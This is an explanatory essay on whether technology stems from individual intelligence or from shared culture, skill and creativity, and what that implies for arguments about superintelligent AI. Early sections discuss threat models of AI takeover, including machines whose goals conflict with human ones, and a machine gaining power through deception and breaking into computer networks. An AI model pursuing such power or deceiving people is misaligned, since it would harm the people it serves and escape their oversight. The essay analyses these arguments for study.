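# Whether technological progress comes from raw intelligence or from creativity, dexterity and communication, and what the answer implies for AI

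## The question and the terms it depends on

Humans decide what happens to almost every other large animal on Earth, and a common explanation is that humans are more intelligent. Many writers on artificial intelligence (AI) therefore warn that a machine far more intelligent than any person would have roughly the same power over humanity that humanity now has over other animals. Whether the warning is sound depends partly on what gave humans their technology. Some people credit the reasoning power of individual minds. Others credit knowledge that people share and build up over generations, or imagination, skilled hands and patient experiment, and they doubt that reasoning power alone would enable a machine to achieve very much.

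In its barest form the argument runs:

1. Humans control the fate of other animals.
2. They do so because of their intelligence.
3. Machines could become far more intelligent than humans.
4. So such machines would control the fate of humans.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom writes that other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, "but we have cleverer brains", and that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. In the same way, he argues, the fate of humans would depend on a machine that surpassed human brains in general intelligence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this "the gorilla problem". *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, from the research group AI Impacts, lists it with several other versions of the argument. In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), Richard Ngo adds that the machines would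 have to be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, and that those goals would have to conflict with human ones. Without these conditions, the argument establishes at most that the machines could take control, which is the claim at issue in the dispute over intelligence.

Premise 3 owes most to I. J. Good, a British statistician and colleague of Alan Turing. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. His famous statement of the idea is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design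 better ones again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", which here means a rapid rise in machine intelligence from AI improving AI. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humans need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. He conceded that humans were ahead in imagination at the time, although machines did routine sums faster and with fewer mistakes. Good (1962) also expected machines to benefit from communicating with one another so well that they could act as a single machine, whereas human committees have to rely on speech, which is slow. He was therefore already considering imagination and communication, which critics now contrast with intelligence.

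The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's passage into a formal argument. He uses "AI+" for a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. If humans can build an AI+, it can build something more intelligent than itself, and enough repetitions lead to AI++. The argument depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He grants that it may fail. If a 10 per cent gain in one generation yields only 5 per cent in the next, and each later gain is half the one before, the compounded gains never exceed about 21 per cent. The thesis would also fail if more intelligent systems were not better designers. That possibility bears closely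 on the whole dispute, because designing things is a large part of what people mean by technology.

### Intelligence in the narrow and the broad sense

People use the word "intelligence" in at least two ways in this debate. In the narrow sense, also called "raw intelligence", it means the reasoning ability that IQ tests measure and that varies from person to person. In the broad sense, it means everything brains do that lets humans achieve what mice cannot, including social skill and control of the hands. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who defend a strong form of the argument, explicitly use the broad sense in *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, a page on their book's website.

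An IQ test sets a person problems involving words, numbers, shapes or patterns and compares the result with other people's. The average score is 100, and about 3 per cent of Americans score above 130, according to *Mainstream Science on Intelligence*, a public statement that 52 researchers signed (another 48 declined and 31 did not reply). The statement describes intelligence as a very general capability that involves reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly and learning quickly from experience, so even the narrow sense of the word covers more than book learning. But an IQ score ranks a person against other people, which makes it a poor measure of anything beyond the human range. An "IQ of 1,000" has no agreed meaning, because on the usual scale, where 15 points make one standard deviation, it would lie sixty standard deviations above the average, where there is nobody to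 compare a machine with.

The single score is based on a statistical finding. Early in the twentieth century the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others, and he proposed a general factor, *g*, to account for it. Later researchers found the same pattern across many populations and kinds of test, as *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* recounts. One common way to estimate *g* is to give many people a varied set of tests and find the weighted sum of their scores that captures the most variation in those scores. If there are *n* tests and every pair correlates at *r*, that sum captures a share of (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. Ten tests that all correlate at 0.5 therefore give 55 per cent. In real batteries the share is typically 40 to 60 per cent, according to *Individual Differences in Attention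 and Intelligence*. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports that the factors from two different batteries correlate highly, so *g* does not depend much on the choice of tests.

Gottfredson (1998), in *The General Intelligence Factor*, reports that most experts on intelligence use *g* as their working definition of it, but what *g* is remains unsettled. The most common view is that some general ability causes scores on different tests to rise and fall together. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* describes a rival account, the sampling model, in which any two tests draw on some of the same basic mental processes, and this overlap is enough to produce the correlations. It makes sense to ask what would happen if a machine had much more *g* if *g* is one underlying ability, but if it is a by-product of overlap, there may be no single thing for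 a machine to have more of.

The philosopher Carlotta Pavese writes in *Intelligence Socialism* that standard intelligence tests have never included manual dexterity or motor coordination. She traces this to a view she calls elitism, which holds that theoretical and intellectual skills such as mathematics and chess have a privileged connection to intelligence that carpentry and sport lack. Most attempts to widen the tests have still left out manual skill. Robert Sternberg's "practical intelligence" covers managing people and solving everyday problems. Howard Gardner did include a bodily intelligence among his seven, but many psychologists answered that he was describing motor skills or aptitudes. Pavese sides with the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who held that a boxer or a surgeon acts intelligently in as full a sense as someone who proves theorems. Others object that this only changes the subject,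 because "intelligence" just means an aptitude for theorising. No experiment will decide between the two usages, but a writer has to choose one and use it consistently.

### How the argument changes with the sense

Taken narrowly, Premise 2 is the claim that humans control gorillas because humans are better at the kind of reasoning that IQ tests measure. This is a historical claim and could be false. AI Impacts lists a rival explanation, that human dominance comes from the ability to communicate and to store information in culture and artefacts, and depends less on how clever each individual is. In the same entry, it notes that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but don't clearly dominate them, and that calculators are better than people at arithmetic but don't control anything. Research on *g* doesn't support the narrow claim either, because it concerns differences between people.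 Those differences may help explain why one child outscores another in the same school, but they can't by themselves explain why humans have schools and other species don't.

In the broad sense of intelligence, premise 2 is close to true by definition. If intelligence is whatever human brains do that lets people achieve what mice cannot, then intelligence put people ahead. The premise still has a little content, because it rules out upright bodies or luck as the main cause, but few critics would contest it.

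The drawback is that "far more intelligent", in premise 3, is now much harder to measure. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) defines intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Chilson and Schwitzgebel see no non-arbitrary way to weigh the many possible goals and environments into one number. For any formula that yields a score, there is another, about equally plausible, that yields a very different one. This matters less if a machine is better than humans at everything, because it then ranks higher under every weighting. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence comes close to that case, since it requires an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect real systems to be superhuman at some tasks and worse than ordinary people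 at others, in which case the ranking depends on the choice of weights.

People can switch between the two senses of "intelligence" partway through the argument without noticing. Someone might accept premise 2 because it is nearly undeniable in the broad sense, then accept premise 3 because machines do well on tests of the narrow kind. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that language models already score above the human average on IQ tests, but deny that this shows a general capacity to deal with the world. A test score can indicate wider abilities in people because the two tend to go together, but correlations that hold among humans need not hold in artificial systems, as Chalmers cautions about *g*. Critics can make the reverse mistake. Evidence that people with very high IQs seldom run countries or found industries, if it holds up, would count against the narrow version of premise 2 but not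 the broad one.

### Shared knowledge, practical skill and creativity

The alternatives to raw intelligence also need definitions. *Cumulative culture* is knowledge and technique that people pass on and improve over generations until no individual could have invented it alone. Bread, for example, depends on wheat that farmers bred over thousands of years and on milling, yeast and ovens, and no single baker worked all of that out. *Tacit knowledge* is know-how that its holder cannot fully put into words and that others pick up by practice or by working beside someone. An experienced baker can feel when dough has been kneaded enough, while a beginner who reads "knead until smooth and elastic" usually has to guess.

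*Dexterity* is skill in handling and making physical things, whether by a person or a robot. Picking up an egg without breaking it takes dexterity, and Pavese cites it as something programmers have found much harder to get machines to do than playing chess. *Creativity* is producing ideas that are both new and useful. The cook who first thought of whipping the liquid from a tin of chickpeas into meringue had a creative idea. Following that cook's recipe is useful but not creative, because the idea is no longer new. A new idea with no use, such as putting chalk in soup, isn't creative either.

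Brains guide the hand that holds an egg and come up with the idea of meringue, so dexterity and creativity are part of intelligence in the broad sense. Two people can therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about whether "intelligence" or "dexterity" drives technology, because they define intelligence differently. Cumulative culture is different because, although intelligence in the broad sense includes the ability to learn from others, the knowledge to be learned is spread across a whole population and its books and tools. A newcomer with an excellent brain but no access to that knowledge would have to start from nearly nothing. So a disagreement about whether brains or accumulated knowledge contributed more to technology is unlikely to be only about words.

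### Two senses of "decisive"

If machines become far more intelligent than humans, their intelligence could be decisive in two senses. It could be enough to transform the pace of technology, or enough to give whoever has it, whether a company, a state or the machine itself, control over everyone else. Good was thinking of the pace of technology in 1959 when he imagined people handing over all the problems of science and technology to machines. Bostrom means power in his chapter "Decisive Strategic Advantage?", and step 4 of the argument also needs the power sense.

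Either could happen without the other. If many competing firms and governments had equally good machines, research might speed up enormously without putting anyone in charge. A machine that was very good at deception and breaking into computer networks might gain a great deal of power without inventing any new technology.

Chalmers separates the two without using the word "intelligence". He defines G as a capacity that amplifies itself, meaning that systems with more of it can build systems with more still. Programming ability is one candidate. H is a capacity that people care about for its own sake. G may explode, but H explodes with it only if large enough gains in G reliably bring gains in H. Chalmers lists the capacity to do science and the capacity to take over the world separately as possible examples of H, and he treats the link between G and each of them as a substantive question.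 Gains in G could bring gains in the capacity to do science but not in the capacity to take over the world, or the reverse.

There are three main positions on what drives technology. The first is that intelligence, usually in the broad sense, is the main driver, so machines with far more of it would also have far more technology. Theorists of cultural evolution hold that the main driver is knowledge that whole populations share and accumulate. The third position is that technology comes mostly from imagination, practical skill and experiment, and that a very high IQ adds little to them.

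## The view that intelligence is the main driver

Most people who hold this view accept that nobody invents much alone, and that language, teaching and cooperation multiply what each person can achieve. But they think brains made all of those possible, so a machine with a far better mind would also be far better at learning, persuading, cooperating and inventing.

### Pinker's cognitive niche

In *The Cognitive Niche*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2010) addresses a puzzle raised by Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin. Wallace could not see how natural selection had given foragers brains capable of mathematics and philosophy, since foraging doesn't seem to require either. He concluded that a higher intelligence had guided human evolution. Pinker replies that foragers do have to reason to get their food.

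Almost everything an animal eats, apart from fruit, is part of some other organism that would be better off keeping it. Prey animals therefore evolve speed, armour or stealth, and plants evolve poisons. The animals that eat them evolve ways round these defences, but that takes many generations. Humans can get round a defence within a lifetime by working out how it operates. Once people discover that soaking a root removes its poison, the plant cannot evolve a new poison fast enough to stop them. Pinker uses John Tooby and Irven DeVore's term "cognitive niche" for this way of life, in which people get what they need by reasoning about cause and effect and by cooperating.

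Pinker's main illustration is the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon's account of Yanomamö men hunting armadillos. The hunters recognise an occupied burrow by the insects around its entrance. They burn smoky material from old termite nests there, seal the other entrances where smoke escapes, and listen for the animal to learn where to dig. On one occasion they dug several holes and missed. One man then tied a knot in a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it so that the others could hear from above where the tunnel ran. They found the armadillo at the next attempt. Pinker credits the success to reasoning, some of it inherited and some improvised, and to cooperation that depended on language.

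In his theory, know-how, cooperation between unrelated people, and grammatical language evolved together because each made the other two more valuable. People can share their knowledge of how to fish and still have it, which they can't do with a fish. Language makes this kind of sharing easy, and unrelated people have reason to cooperate when they can help each other a lot at little loss to themselves. Cooperation in turn makes language worth having, since nobody gains by sharing useful information with an enemy.

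Pinker gives brains only part of the credit. Grasping hands and upright walking came before large brains and tools, and he suggests that good hands made it useful to be able to imagine how to change things. He also thinks that hunting for meat and living in groups rewarded intelligence. The effect of group life is less certain than that of hands, because living in a group can also reduce uncertainty and so the need for cognition, as Hahn, Sergiou and colleagues (2025) point out in *The coevolution of cognition and sociality*.

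Science requires much more abstract reasoning than hunting does. Pinker thinks people manage it by extending ideas about space and force to other subjects. English speakers, for example, say that a messenger went from Paris to Istanbul and also that a meeting went from three to four o'clock. An object's position behaves logically like the value of a variable, and a push behaves like a cause, so a mind that can reason about moving objects has much of what it needs for science. He adds that this doesn't come easily, since untaught people's ideas about motion resemble medieval physics more than Newton's.

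That concession matters because people with much the same brains lived without science for most of human history. Even if their brains made science possible, something else has to explain why it developed when it did. The figures Pinker cites on hunting also suggest that reasoning ability isn't enough on its own. Hunter-gatherer men don't produce as many calories as they eat until they are 18, and their output keeps rising until they are 32. Pinker concludes that hunting depends on knowledge that takes years to acquire.

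Culture may also have partly driven the evolution of intelligence. *The origins of human cumulative culture* treats humans' advanced cognitive abilities as a result of selection for passing on culture efficiently. Pinker sees no need to give cultural evolution a primary role, and he proposes looking for signs of selection in genes that affect intelligence, language and social behaviour. Such signs would be evidence against the view that culture explains everything. But they would not help decide between Pinker's theory and *The origins of human cumulative culture*, since selection for better learners would also leave marks on those genes.

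### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Pinker's paper covers only the evolution of human minds. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asks what would happen if a mind could work directly on improving minds. He usually defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", meaning the ability to bring about preferred outcomes in many areas without wasting computation. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure.

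"Returns on cognitive reinvestment" are the gains a mind gets from using its intelligence to create more capable minds. It might use more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms to research how to build larger, faster or better designed minds, which can then do the next round of research. Whether this process takes off depends on how much each round improves the minds.

Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. In a reactor, *k* is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. Applied to minds, *k* is how much further improvement each unit of improvement makes possible. After many rounds, the total is 1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ and so on. If *k* is 0.5, the total never exceeds 2, but if *k* is even slightly above 1, the total grows without limit.

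The speed also depends on how long each round takes. In Fermi's reactor *k* was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If *k* had been 1.0006 without counting the delayed neutrons, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky stresses that he uses the example to explain the idea, not to argue that minds behave like uranium.

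He describes three possibilities for AI:

- **Fizzle (*k* below 1).** Each further gain in performance takes exponentially more computing power, so self-improvement soon stalls.
- **Combustion (*k* just above 1).** AI speeds up growth gradually across the whole economy, which is roughly the view he attributes to the economist Robin Hanson, with whom he debated the subject at length.
- **Explosion (*k* well above 1, with short rounds).** An AI improves itself faster than people can react.

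Yudkowsky expects an intelligence explosion because an AI could improve its own intelligence. People have used the gains from farming, science and computers to improve almost everything except their own brains, which they had no way to redesign. An AI could rewrite its own software or rent more computers without waiting for anyone to build a new chip factory.

### What hominid evolution suggests about those returns

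Nobody has watched a mind redesign itself, so Yudkowsky looks for evidence in the evolution of humans and their extinct relatives, the hominids. If intelligence became steadily harder to improve, later improvements should have taken far longer than earlier ones. By his round figures, the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took 3.2 million years, and the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* took 1.8 million. The comparison assumes that the second step was about as large as the first, and he calls his short version "incredibly oversimplified". He adds that the record of brain sizes, tools and campfires also looks like steady or accelerating progress.

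A more careful argument starts from brain size. A human brain is about four times as large as a chimpanzee's and uses about a fifth of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation allows the brain to do the same work with 19 per cent of the body's energy instead of 20. If extra thinking were of little use, natural selection should favour a smaller brain and leave the saved energy for other uses. Hominid brains grew instead. Yudkowsky infers that better algorithms made additional brain tissue more valuable, and that extra thinking remained worth the energy it used. He also infers that the algorithms account for most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees, because evolution can enlarge an organ fairly quickly.

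He draws a third argument from population genetics. A mutation that gives its bearer a reproductive advantage of *s* has a probability of about 2*s* of spreading through a whole population of size *N*, and takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to do so. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage has a 6 per cent chance of spreading and takes about 875 generations. With a 0.3 per cent advantage, the chance is 0.6 per cent and the time is about 8,750 generations. Only a few hundred thousand generations separate humans from their common ancestor with chimpanzees. If each improvement to the brain had brought much less benefit than the one before, evolution would soon have slowed almost to a halt.

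Evolution kept getting good results from modest changes to brains, even though it is a blind process that never got better at designing them. Yudkowsky reasons that designers who become more capable with every success should progress much faster.

The argument's weak point is that natural selection rewards having more surviving children, which is a poor measure of the ability to invent things. If hominids preferred the cleverest mates, for example, a slightly cleverer individual could have had many more children without being much better at solving problems. Yudkowsky acknowledges this possibility. He also notes that Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, so the benefits of a larger brain may have levelled off by then.

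A bigger difficulty is that he compares brains with what whole societies have achieved. Humans have landed on the Moon and chimpanzees haven't, but there are far more humans, and they can pass on what they learn. Yudkowsky compares this to an investor whose portfolio has gained 20 per cent: the more of the gain that came from shares, the less can have come from bonds. Similarly, any part of human success that is due to writing cannot also be due to better brains.

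He then takes the objection further than many critics do, suggesting that the decisive change may have been that humans became able to accumulate knowledge at all. That first step might have multiplied a society's achievements enormously, while further increases might add much less. If so, the largest gain has already happened, and a more intelligent machine would not repeat it.

Yudkowsky doubts that humans, as such a young species, have already crossed every important threshold. They can't copy their skills directly into one another, rewrite their own mental software or carry out long calculations without mistakes. He also asks why printing brought such large gains if the important threshold was speech or writing. Printing is a good counterexample to the idea that all such gains are over. But it didn't make individual brains more powerful, so it supports the importance of communication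 at least as much as that of intelligence. Its implication for AI, if any, is that machines might gain a great deal from sharing knowledge more efficiently than people do.

### Charisma, aim and culture as the work of brains

Yudkowsky and Soares argue on the website of their 2025 book If Anyone Builds It that intelligence includes social and physical skills. They are answering a common objection that the cleverest people don't run the world, and that politicians, chief executives and pop stars often owe their success to charm. They agree with this, but say that it uses the word "intelligence" too narrowly, as films do when they portray intelligent characters as good at chess or history and bad with people. Charisma and the abilities to move a crowd to tears and to aim a rifle also come from processes in the brain, many of them unconscious. An AI that surpassed humans in this broad sense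 would therefore also be a better orator and a better shot.

This shows that charm requires a brain. It is less convincing as an account of where the abilities come from, because brains don't produce them alone. A soldier also needs good eyes and steady arms. An orator benefits from a voice, a face, a reputation, and listeners who are willing to be led by someone like themselves. A machine could acquire equivalents of some of these, but improving its mind would not automatically provide them.

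On this view, culture and communication are also products of intelligence. A chimpanzee raised in a human home is surrounded by people, tools and books but still does not learn engineering. Yudkowsky also compares humans and chimpanzees in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he imagines someone arguing that even if chimpanzees could transfer skills directly from one brain to another, they would probably not understand linear algebra in a million years. If so, better communication cannot make up for being unable to understand what others communicate.

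This is a good argument that human brains are necessary for human technology, but it doesn't show that they are sufficient, since a human child who grew up with no access to other people's knowledge wouldn't learn engineering either. Technology requires both the brain and the culture, so asking which contributed more is like asking whether a rectangle owes its area to its length or its width. The imagined speaker makes a similar point, calling it a "joint causal dependency". It is also unclear whether the chimpanzee lacks reasoning ability or the ability to learn from others through language. Both count as intelligence in the broad sense, but only the first is close to what IQ tests measure.

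Another problem is that humans and chimpanzees are a single example. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* suggests looking at other pairs of species that differ in intelligence, such as chimpanzees and leopards. Chimpanzees are presumably more intelligent, yet leopards sometimes kill and eat them. Perhaps intelligence brings dominance only above some level, or only together with other advantages.

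Yudkowsky's best example of one outstanding mind beating many ordinary ones comes from chess. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played a game over the internet against a team of more than 50,000 people, about 5,000 of whom voted on a typical move. The team played far better than its strongest members could have alone, but Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that people combine their abilities inefficiently, because they can only talk to each other and can't copy a skill or a train of thought. He later added that Kasparov had read the team's online discussions during the game, which considerably weakens the evidence. Kasparov had also learned from generations of other players, so the game compares one expert with a crowd rather than intelligence with culture.

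### Whether the broad definition settles the argument

A machine better than humans at everything brains do would, by definition, be more persuasive and more dexterous than they are. But a machine that is improving in some of these abilities may not improve in the others. Humans acquired them together because evolution had to produce whole animals that could survive, whereas engineers can build a system that proves theorems without giving it hands.

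Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be uneven in this way and call it "strange intelligence", in contrast to human "familiar intelligence". They draw on the philosopher Susan Schneider, who describes current chatbots as savant systems, which do some things much better than people but do badly at things most adults find easy. In February 2026, Chilson and Schwitzgebel gave everyday visual scenes and manual dexterity as examples of what AI systems still did badly.

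The objection to a single scale applies directly to the intelligence explosion, because plotting the rise of intelligence over time requires a single quantity for the vertical axis. Suppose people score 5 for research and 5 for handling objects, and a machine scores 9 and 3. If research has a share *w* of the total weight, the machine's overall score is 9*w* + 3(1 − *w*), which is above 5 whenever *w* is more than a third. If the machine's research score then rises to 20 while its handling score stays at 3, its overall score is above 5 whenever *w* is more than about 0.12. On most weightings its intelligence has risen sharply, even though its ability to handle objects hasn't improved.

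Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that one absurd mistake doesn't show that an AI system is generally weak. Researchers can make tiny changes to a picture, invisible to people, that cause an image-recognition system to mislabel it, and critics have taken such errors as proof that the systems understand nothing. But people fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that they lack general intelligence.

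One reply is that rough comparisons still make sense. *Is “human-level intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, another page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, points out that chimpanzees communicate, use tools and have many impressive skills, yet are clearly not on the same level as humans, who have built an advanced civilisation. Aliens with technology like ours might swim better and walk worse than we do, but it would still be useful to say they had reached our level. Chilson and Schwitzgebel could accept much of this, since they agree that a chess program is narrower than a person by almost any plausible standard. Their objection is stronger when a machine is far ahead of humans in some ways and behind in others.

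The better reply is to argue without a scale of intelligence. In his 2013 paper Yudkowsky also offers a deliberately loose description of intelligence as the "smartish stuff coming out of brains", and says that if something can build vast technology, it hardly matters whether people call it intelligent. His argument then requires only that machines become very good at particular tasks, above all at designing better machines. Yudkowsky expects a rational agent to work on whatever is holding it back, so an AI that was excellent at research but limited by slow robotic hands would try to develop faster ones.

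He argues that thinking is usually what limits research, since most laboratories close at night so that the researchers can sleep, whereas astronomers and particle physicists schedule every minute on their instruments. This shows that people are the limiting factor in most laboratories, but those people also pipette, solder and look after animals. A machine that could do only their thinking might still have to wait for them to do the manual work.

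Yudkowsky recognises that building new instruments and manipulators takes much longer than rewriting software, and compares the wait to the delayed neutrons that slowed Fermi's reactor. He thought an AI might avoid this delay by working out how proteins fold, then ordering custom proteins and using them to build molecular machines. DeepMind's AlphaFold now predicts protein structures very well, but no such machines have followed. However, AlphaFold is a specialised tool, while the AI in Yudkowsky's scenario could also design the machines and plan how to get them built.

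## The view that shared and accumulated knowledge is the main driver

Theorists of cultural evolution think human brains contribute to technology mainly by letting people learn from one another. In the 1980s Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson published mathematical models of how this learning produces cumulative culture, and Joseph Henrich and Michael Muthukrishna have since developed the idea into a general theory of where inventions come from.

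Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016) argue in *Innovation in the collective brain* that an invention doesn't depend on any particular genius, just as a thought doesn't depend on any particular neuron. They call a population whose members learn from one another, and so invent as a group, a "collective brain". They reject a picture of invention that they find in Pinker's earlier writing, where someone "knuckles down, racks his brain, musters his ingenuity" and produces something new.

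### How a population can invent without a genius

Suppose the people of a fishing village make nets. Beginners copy someone whose nets catch a lot of fish, or whom others already admire. Most copies are slightly worse than the original, but a few are better because the beginner tried something new or made a lucky mistake. The next beginners copy the makers of the better nets, so the improvements spread and the failures die out. After many rounds the village may have excellent nets, although nobody there can explain why the knots hold.

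New ideas also come from combining old ones. If hunters already put barbs on their spears, someone may try a barb on a fishhook. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart?*, regard most innovations as recombinations of this kind. They point out that different people often invent the same thing independently, as happened with calculus and the telephone. One would expect this if the ingredients were already in circulation. The population must then retain what it has found, and a technique is more likely to survive the death of its best practitioner if a hundred people know it than if only two do.

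The same process may explain why human brains grew so large. Muthukrishna and Henrich propose that knowledge learned from others, such as how to hunt, find tubers and cook, gave humans the extra energy that larger brains needed. Larger brains could hold more of this knowledge and add to it, and more knowledge kept more people alive. Larger groups then offered more to learn, which favoured children who spent longer learning and were better at choosing whom to copy.

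In their computer simulation of this feedback, cumulative culture arises only under a narrow set of conditions. People have to copy accurately and live in fairly large, well-connected groups, and no small minority can have most of the offspring. It also helps if their ancestors were good at working things out for themselves, since otherwise nobody would have known anything worth copying. This partly supports Pinker's view, because it means individual intelligence helped get culture started.

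Henrich and Muthukrishna nevertheless claim that the 56 billion neurons the human lineage gained over about two million years were "for" learning from others and passing knowledge on, not for solving problems on one's own. The simulation can't establish this, because it shows only that the feedback could have produced large brains, not that it did. Across species, brain size correlates with group size and the length of childhood, as the theory predicts, but rival theories of brain evolution make some of the same predictions. And a brain that became better at storing and organising other people's knowledge may well have become better at reasoning too.

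Culture also improves individual minds within a lifetime. Someone who has learned to use fractions can solve problems that an equally gifted person who hasn't cannot. Muthukrishna and Henrich think such effects help explain why average IQ scores have risen so much. If they are right, even intelligence in the narrow sense is partly a product of culture.

### What sets the rate of invention

Muthukrishna and Henrich argue that a collective brain's rate of invention depends on how large and connected it is, how accurately its members pass on knowledge, and how diverse they are.

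A larger population has more lucky accidents, more people who might notice them, and less risk of losing a rare skill, so the same person will seem more creative in a large network than in a small one. More contact between people usually helps too, but only up to a point. If everyone hears about the first workable solution immediately, they may all start improving it and abandon alternatives that look worse at first but would have turned out better. Henrich and Muthukrishna's example is the electric car. More than a third of the cars that American manufacturers built in 1900 were electric, but Ford's Model T beat them on price and range from 1908, and they largely disappeared for a century. The example isn't very clear, since the batteries of the time might have lost to petrol however well connected engineers were.

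Fidelity depends partly on how easy the task is to learn, whether experts tolerate learners standing close by, and whether anyone teaches them. Schools and writing raise fidelity a great deal. Diversity matters because people who all know the same things have little to combine. It can come from different trades, languages, training or upbringing, and heavy contact tends to reduce it. A society that wants more inventions may therefore have to choose between spreading its best ideas quickly and keeping a wide variety of them.

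### Henrich's model of skill and population

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, gave a formula for how skills change when people copy the best. He wanted to explain why the Tasmanians apparently lost many of their more complex tools after rising seas cut them off from Australia, but the formula applies to any skill that people learn by imitation. Henrich (2006) later explained that he had meant "skill" to include knowledge.

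The model has *N* learners, and each has a level of skill, which could be how straight an arrow they can make. In every round, all of them try to copy the most skilled person. Their results follow a Gumbel distribution, which looks like a bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. Two numbers describe it:

- α is the loss in copying, meaning how far the most common result falls below the skill of the person copied.
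- β is the spread of the results. When β is large, learners end up with very different levels of skill, and a few surpass the person they copied.

The average skill then changes in each round by

−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

where ln *N* is the natural logarithm of *N*, which increases by about 0.69 whenever *N* doubles.

The formula is the gain from copying the best person instead of an average one, minus the loss from copying imperfectly. In a Gumbel distribution the best of *N* people is, on average, β ln *N* above the mean, so a larger group tends to have a better person to copy. The most common result of copying is α below the person copied, but the long upper tail raises the average result by 0.577β, so the average loss is α − 0.577β. If *N* is 1, there is no choice of whom to copy, so the gain β ln *N* is zero and only the loss remains.

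Average skill rises when the gain exceeds the loss, which happens when ln *N* is greater than α/β − 0.577. The population therefore has to be larger than

e^(α/β − 0.577)

For a skill with α/β = 7, the threshold is e^6.423, or about 616 learners. If β is 1 and α is 7, average skill rises by about 0.5 per round with 1,000 learners and falls by about 0.7 per round with 300, even though the learners are just as able and try just as hard.

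The threshold is very sensitive to difficulty. It rises to about 1,670 learners if α/β is 8 instead of 7, and falls to about 230 if α/β is 6. A shrinking population can therefore lose its most difficult skills while its simple ones keep improving. Henrich adds that a gifted individual can't easily prevent the loss. In a small population, they may reinvent a complex tool, but it will disappear again if too few people are there to learn it well.

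These results depend on some simplifying assumptions, above all that everyone can tell who is best and has access to that person. Henrich tested two other assumptions. The pattern stayed the same when he replaced the Gumbel distribution with the logistic, which is also common. Letting learners copy their parents some of the time made skill change more slowly but didn't move the threshold.

Henrich's model doesn't test the effect of better minds, because it assumes that all human groups have the same mental abilities. That assumption is sensible when comparing Tasmanians with their neighbours, but it means the model can't show that population matters and brains don't, though people sometimes take it as evidence for this. Henrich also says that α and β depend on how people think as well as on the task. Learners who understood more of what they saw would presumably have a lower α, and with β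 at 1, lowering α from 7 to 6 has the same effect as multiplying the population by 2.7. A species of much better learners could therefore maintain complex technology in much smaller groups.

Improvement also requires some variation, whether from mistakes or deliberate experiments. If every learner reproduced the best person's skill exactly, α and β would both be zero and the formula would give no change. Everyone would reach the best person's level in one round and stay there.

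### Levy on machines without culture

The philosopher Neil Levy applies the theory to AI in *The Earthling's Secret Weapon* (2016). He uses the name "Martian model" for the idea that humans succeed by reasoning their way out of trouble, after the film *The Martian*, in which a stranded astronaut survives by applying science. Levy thinks the model is false and that it leads people to fear superintelligent machines, because those who credit human success to intelligence will expect a more intelligent machine to be more successful.

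He uses "intelligence" to mean the problem-solving power that people have because of their clever brains, and he claims that it isn't much more impressive than that of gorillas or baboons. He cites European explorers who died in places where local people knew how to live. He also cites an experiment in which chimpanzees and human children watched someone pull in sweets using a rake with its teeth pointing down, which let many of the sweets slip through the gaps. The chimpanzees turned the rake over and did better, while the children copied what they had seen. He points out that human mastery of the world has grown enormously over the last 50,000 years, while human intelligence probably hasn't. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) similarly distinguishes an individual's intelligence from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, for example with technological artefacts.

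This is good evidence that intelligence isn't sufficient, but it doesn't support the comparison with gorillas. The explorers could have learned what the local people knew, as Levy himself says, while a gorilla couldn't, just as a chimpanzee raised in a human home can't learn engineering.

Levy takes seriously the possibility that machines might not need culture. For instance, people are bad at judging their own theories because they look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. Scientists compensate by criticising their rivals' theories. Engineers could perhaps build a machine without this bias, which could then do alone what takes a community of people. Levy replies that some mental shortcuts are unavoidable however fast the machine is, because endless considerations might be relevant even to choosing a restaurant. Levy also argues that a group may explore a question better if each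 member defends a favourite theory than if all are impartial, so removing the bias might make the group worse at finding the truth.

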